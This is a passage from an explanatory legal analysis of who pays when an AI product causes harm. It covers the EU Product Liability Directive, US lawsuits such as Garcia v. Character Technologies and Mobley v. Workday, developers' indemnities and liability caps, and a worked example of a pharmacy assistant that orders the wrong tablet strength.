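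SBB, the Swiss national railway, owned the tunnel's track, and its freight company was running the train, but the wagon belonged to someone else. Under the usual European contract for wagons, the owner is liable to the train operator only if the owner was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when a wheel cracks despite receiving the required maintenance.

Swiss critics of this rule want wagon owners to bear more of the risk because the owners earn money from the wagons and choose the wheels. The owners reply that liability without fault would raise insurance costs and push freight onto the roads. In September 2025 the Swiss transport authority also ordered stricter checks on wheels, and owners objected to one country setting rules for wagons that travel across Europe.

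The critics have the better argument about incentives, at least for wheels. A train operator that picks up hundreds of other companies' wagons can inspect only what is visible, but the owner can buy a more durable wheel or have it tested more often. A leasing company has less reason to do either if it never pays for a broken wheel.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has settled a similar argument about AI in favour of liability without fault, at least for makers. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive makes clear that software, including AI that runs on a remote server, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

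The maker of the finished product is liable for its defects. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. In the pharmacy case, the software firm makes the product and the developer makes a component. A customer who took the wrong tablets could sue either or both, and each could owe the full amount.

A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions that the product's maker gave it. This defence should protect the developer if the model confused two drugs because the software firm's tool had supplied the wrong record, but probably not if the model ignored a correct record.

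Customers would struggle to prove any of this without the companies' logs. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult.

Makers also remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for instance through software updates. This rule covers a developer that replaces a hosted model, but not one that released its weights and lost control of the copies. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

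The pharmacy chain is usually neither the manufacturer nor a component supplier. But if it put its own name on the assistant, the directive would treat it as a manufacturer. That could increase the chain's liability, even though its duties under the AI Act would stay the same.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It also does little for a customer who complains that the chain used a sound product badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the AI Act doesn't give citizens a right to sue for breaches either. The customer would therefore have to prove the chain's negligence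 under national law.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts are working out the same questions case by case, and the first important cases differ in whom the plaintiffs chose to sue.

| Case | Defendants | Role | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Developer that runs its own chatbot, and an alleged supplier | Most claims survived in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
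| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI and its chief executive | Developer that runs its own chatbot | Filed in August 2025 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday | Company that sells hiring software to employers | Allowed in May 2025 to proceed on behalf of many older applicants |
| *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | UnitedHealth and its subsidiaries | Health insurer that used an algorithm | Contract claims survived in February 2025 |

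*Garcia* matters most for dividing liability between companies. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. She alleged that Google, which did not run the chatbot, had supplied technology used to build it. The judge treated the app as a product for some of her claims and allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component to proceed. The parties settled, so no appeal court has reviewed that reasoning.

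In *Mobley*, a job applicant sued the software company Workday but not the employers that had rejected him. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it some of their hiring work. A supplier therefore cannot assume that only its customers will be sued. In *Lokken*, by contrast, the patients' families sued the insurer's group over decisions to stop paying for care.

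None of these rulings decided who had caused the harm, but a Florida jury did so in a case about Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. In August 2025 it set the damages for a fatal crash at $129 million and held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under Florida's rules, Tesla owed only its share of that sum, about $43 million, though the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Under European joint liability, an injured person could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla.

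### What developers promise their customers

A company that has compensated an injured person can try to recover the money from its suppliers, and its contracts with them determine who ultimately pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a particular kind of claim. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other.

In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against certain claims that their services infringed copyright or other intellectual property. They made no such promise for claims by people injured by a customer's product. Both capped most liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI also required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built.

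Developers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They may charge a software firm a few thousand euros without knowing whether its product recommends films or orders heart tablets. But a cap based on fees doesn't reflect how much harm a product can do, and it shrinks every year as models get cheaper.

### One wrong prescription and three companies

Suppose the pharmacy assistant orders the wrong strength of a heart tablet for a customer in an EU country, and the customer suffers lasting injuries. A court sets the damages at €900,000. It finds that the model ignored a correct record, that the software firm had skipped a test that would have caught this error, and that the chain's pharmacist should have noticed it. It puts the developer's share at 30%, the software firm's at 50% and the chain's at 20%. Assume also that national law makes the chain jointly liable with the two makers.

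With joint liability, the customer can collect the full damages from whichever company is easiest to sue, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. In the second row of the table, the customer sues the software firm. The developer has agreed to reimburse the firm for harm caused by the model, which is more than most standard terms offer, but only up to €60,000, the equivalent of one year's fees. In the last two rows, the software firm is insolvent and has no insurance.

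| Situation | Customer receives | Developer pays | Software firm pays | Chain pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, and everyone can pay | €900,000 | €270,000 | €450,000 | €180,000 |
| Same, but with the developer's cap | €900,000 | €60,000 | €660,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint liability, software firm insolvent | €900,000 | €540,000 | €0 | €360,000 |
| Each company owes only its own share, software firm insolvent | €450,000 | €270,000 | €0 | €180,000 |

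The third row divides the software firm's missing €450,000 between the other two in proportion to their own shares. Some legal systems would divide it differently, and might leave most of it with the company the customer happened to sue.

The cap saves the developer €210,000 as long as the software firm can pay. But a bill of €660,000 could easily bankrupt a small software firm, and the customer would then turn to the developer. The cap would not protect the developer from that claim, because the customer never signed the contract and the directive does not let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract. The developer would then pay €540,000, twice its own share, so it has a financial reason to check that the companies it supplies in medicine carry enough insurance.

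If the developer proved that the model was not defective, the chain would be the only solvent party left and would owe the full €900,000, even though it was only 20% at fault. That debt would bankrupt an independent pharmacy with one shop, so such a pharmacy should ask for proof of the software firm's insurance before it signs.

If each company owes only its own share, the customer bears half the loss. A compensation fund could cover that half. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches to harm from AI agents: lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose how they work, and funds that pay victims regardless of fault. Immunity might make companies more open with investigators, but it would leave this customer with nothing unless a fund came with it. A fund would pay the customer quickly, but it would need to charge companies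 more for riskier products, or they would have less reason to prevent mistakes.

### Promises that nobody can keep

An indemnity is worth only as much as the company giving it can pay. If the software firm promises to cover the chain's losses "without limit" but has €100,000 in the bank and no suitable insurance, the promise is worth about €100,000. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies, so the chain should read the firm's insurance policy as well as the certificate.

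Compulsory insurance would help, but not by itself. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report on AI policy for California, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law never makes the developer pay when someone is given the wrong tablet, its insurer has nothing to cover and no reason to ask how the developer tests its model on drug names.

Readers can often recognise a poor investigation by its recommendations. If the only recommendation is to retrain the pharmacist, the investigators have probably stopped at the last person who could have caught the error. If RAIB had stopped at the driver in its Sandilands investigation, it would have recommended better training for tram drivers and no changes to the curve. The report on the wrong tablet should also explain why the software firm skipped its test and why the developer's tests missed the fault.

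Settlements can hide the same information. The companies may pay the customer on condition that nobody discusses the case, so other pharmacies using the same model get no warning. Before any accident, the companies' contracts should say that confidentiality never stops either side from giving the facts to a safety investigator or warning other customers about a fault.
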